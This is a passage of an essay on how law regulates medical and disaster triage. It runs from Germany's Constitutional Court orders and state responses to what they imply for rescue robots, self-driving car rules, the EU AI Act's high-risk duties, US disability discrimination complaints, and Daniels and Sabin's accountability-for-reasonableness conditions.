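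The 2021 order required the federal parliament to act, but the 2025 order took away most of its power to do so. The Library of Congress mentions one way parliament could still regulate triage, through the contracts between doctors and patients, but parliament said when it passed the law that it did not want to use this method. The states now have the power to legislate, and the duty to protect disabled people remains.

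In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people called on the states to agree on uniform rules quickly, because survival should not depend on where a person lives. The Berlin government agreed that all 16 states need the same rules when it answered *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), a written question from state parliament member Catrin Wahlen. In June 2026, four and a half years after the court had demanded action as soon as possible, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026), the conference of state health ministers, resolved without a dissenting vote that a law was necessary. The ministers also decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states could pass one or a federal law was needed after all.

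Until somebody does, doctors decide at their own discretion, within professional standards. According to Heuking, a doctor can no longer be charged simply for departing from the 2022 criterion, but following it is no defence if the decision falls below those standards.

*Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the ruling and argued that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case needs its own carefully weighed decision. The court, however, held that the states could legislate. The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, from an alliance of German disability organisations, argues that preventing discrimination is not a medical skill, so legislators should set the limits and doctors should make the final decision within them. This division seems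 better. Doctors are the right people to judge whether a patient will survive pneumonia, and the 2021 order left that judgement to them, but medical training does not settle whether the patient's life expectancy after recovery should count.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat would go further than the 2022 law in one respect. If several patients each have a real chance of surviving intensive care, it wants no comparison of their chances, because comparing invites prejudice. Doctors would then need another way to choose, which the paper does not specify. Suppose they tossed a coin between a patient with an 80% chance and one with a 20% chance, both of whom would die untreated. On average, they would save three fewer people in every ten such choices than if they always treated the patient with the better chance. The proposal is much more attractive when the chances are close. If they were 55% and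 50%, the coin would save only one fewer person in every 40 choices, and a doctor's prejudice could easily account for the whole five-point difference.

### Borrowing the German criterion for a robot

The 2022 law would never have applied to a rescue robot after an earthquake, but an engineer looking for a lawful objective might well borrow its criterion, "current and short-term probability of survival". Coding that criterion literally could produce a bad result. In the example of one ambulance and three casualties, the machine would take the healthiest first, which gives 1.20 expected survivors, compared with 1.45 for the best order.

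The criterion works better in intensive care because most patients who need a ventilator will die without one, so their chance of surviving with treatment is nearly the same as the benefit of treatment. Disaster casualties differ much more in how well they would do if they waited for treatment. A legislature that wanted robots to save the most people would have to refer to how much treatment raises the chance of survival, and specify when rescuers should measure survival.

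The German rulings also leave open whether rescuers may favor a larger group over a smaller one. The 2021 order states that respect for human dignity prohibits weighing life against life, and cites the court's 2006 judgment against a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. That judgment does not obviously forbid a rule of saving the larger group, because a pilot who shoots down an airliner kills the passengers, whereas a robot that goes to three trapped people instead of one kills nobody. Neither triage order addresses the point, because each concerned one patient competing with another for a bed.

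A law on robots might avoid the doctors' main objection, which concerns their freedom of therapy. Software has no such freedom, and a statute on the order in which drones search buildings would not tell any doctor how to treat a patient. The objection would apply if the law required medics to follow the machine's ranking.

### A priority rule for self-driving cars

Germany's federal parliament has already legislated on a machine's priorities, in a field where its power was clear. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to meet three conditions:

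- The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider how important each is, and human life comes first.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not give anyone extra weight because of personal characteristics.

Expressed as an objective function, the German statute gives life lexical priority over property and forbids weights for age, sex or status. A car that followed the preference for the young found in the Moral Machine experiment would be illegal in Germany. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry had recommended a similar ban in 2017. The commission also said that victims must not be offset against one another, but it thought that general programming to reduce the number of people injured might be justifiable. The statute has no explicit rule on the number of people harmed.

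A triage machine could not simply adopt the third condition. A car can treat everyone in its path alike, but a triage machine has to distinguish between casualties by their injuries, which are personal characteristics in the ordinary sense. A triage law would need an exception for medical condition, like the one for "urgent medical reasons" in the Geneva Convention. Legislators would then have to decide whether the machine may use age to predict survival. If they banned this, a program trained on camera images could still infer age from how people walk, so inspectors would have to test the machine's rankings as well as read its list of inputs.

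### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general law on triage machines. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that set priorities for dispatching ambulances, firefighters or police. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

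The developer of a high-risk system must identify and reduce risks, check the training data for bias, test accuracy, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and step in. Before using a listed system, a public body such as a fire service must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The developer must also write technical documentation covering what the system "is designed to optimise for" and how much its parameters matter.

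That last duty would have helped in the liver scheme, where a five-year limit in the score went largely unnoticed. But the Act does not specify what a triage system should optimise. One company could build a robot to maximise the expected number of lives saved, and another could build one to maximise the expected years of life saved. In the flooded building, the two robots would go to different rooms. Both companies could document their aims, test their sensors and meet these duties, though discrimination law might still stop the second robot. European standards bodies are writing the technical details through committees made up largely of industry experts, so engineers will have considerable influence over what counts as adequate.

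The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would leave out a battlefield robot. It is also unclear whether a drone that only searches for casualties counts as a triage system. Such a drone doesn't rank casualties, but its route can determine which of them medics reach in time.

### Discrimination complaints in the United States

American disability groups challenged their states' triage plans in 2020, mainly through complaints to the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights. The Americans with Disabilities Act and older laws forbid discrimination by public bodies and by hospitals that take federal money. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. The state dropped the plan in April 2020, after the office opened a review.

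Utah revised its plan that August. It removed long-term life expectancy as a factor and required an individual assessment of each patient's short-term prospects, which brought it close to the German criterion, though on a different legal basis. Hospitals also had to consider adjusting their scoring tools for people with existing disabilities. These cases ended in agreements, and no court set a rule for other states.

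The point about scoring tools also applies to machines. In the Sacco Triage Method, a third of the points depend on a casualty's response to a command or to pain. A man who has been paralysed from the neck down for years, and who has a minor gunshot wound but normal breathing and pulse, would score 8 instead of 12 if he got no points for response. The method's formula would then put his chance of survival at 71% instead of 98%. This mistake could move him up or down the order, depending on how many ambulances there are. A medic who talked to him would probably notice it, but a drone would need a rule written by someone who had anticipated such cases.

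In 1992 the same federal department rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its Medicaid patients, partly because the ranking relied on a telephone poll in which residents rated life with various impairments. The department thought the answers reflected stereotypes about disability. A rescue service that based its weights on a public survey could meet the same objection, however many people it surveyed. In a 2024 rule, the department told federally funded health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Like the EU's duties, the rule did not set the priorities themselves.

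### When people who lose can accept a rule

Discrimination law rules out some objectives but leaves many lawful ones, and somebody will lose under each of them. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked in the 1990s what could make such a rule legitimate. They were writing about health insurers that refuse to pay for treatments. People disagree too much about principles, they argued, for any one principle to justify a refusal to everybody, so the decision has to come from a fair process. Their account, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

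1. **Publicity.** The decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
3. **Appeal and revision.** People can challenge decisions, and the rule can change in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

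A machine could meet the publicity condition better than a doctor can, because a rescue service can publish the machine's formula, including its weights and its definition of survival, but nobody can publish in advance what a tired surgeon will decide. The service would have to publish the formula before a disaster, in language that residents understand. The documentation required by the AI Act would not be enough, because developers have to show it only to regulators. A learned model is harder to disclose, since residents could not interpret its millions of numbers. The service could instead publish how the model ranks a few hundred hypothetical casualties.

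Requiring reasons to be relevant easily rules out some of them, such as a casualty's wealth. The requirement is less helpful for a farmer who lives two valleys from the drone base. He might accept that a drone should save as many people as it can, but not that the service should keep all its drones in the city because the hangar there is cheap. He can object to that reason only if the service explains how it chose the site.

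The appeal condition is the hardest to meet for a machine that acts in seconds. An insurer's customer may have weeks to contest a refusal, but a casualty who is bleeding to death has no time and may be unconscious. A medic who can override the robot is a partial substitute for an appeal, if she is in contact with it and notices the mistake. A review afterwards cannot help the person who died, but it can change the formula for the next disaster.

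People could also go to court before a disaster, as the German complainants did. The Federal Constitutional Court required them to show only a real risk, not that a doctor had already refused them a bed. Such a case would be easier to prove against a machine than against doctors, because nobody can test in advance how doctors will decide. An expert could give the software 1,000 pairs of simulated casualties who have the same injuries and prospects and differ only in whether they use a wheelchair. If the software ranked the wheelchair user second in 700 pairs, a court would have strong evidence of discrimination before anyone was hurt. The court would need access to the software, and the expert would have to repeat the test after every important update.

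The slow response to the German court's 2021 order is discouraging for enforcement, as is the British liver scheme's delay in making changes that its own advisers had agreed. A regulator that could ground a drone until its operator complied would have more leverage, but grounding it could lead to deaths if an earthquake struck before then.

Daniels and Sabin do not require that the people affected by a rule help to write it, but the Deutscher Behindertenrat does. It wants disability organisations to have at least as large a part in drafting new triage laws as medical societies. Their members could point out, for example, that needing help to get dressed is not a sign that someone will die of pneumonia. That advice might have kept the frailty scale out of DIVI's recommendations.
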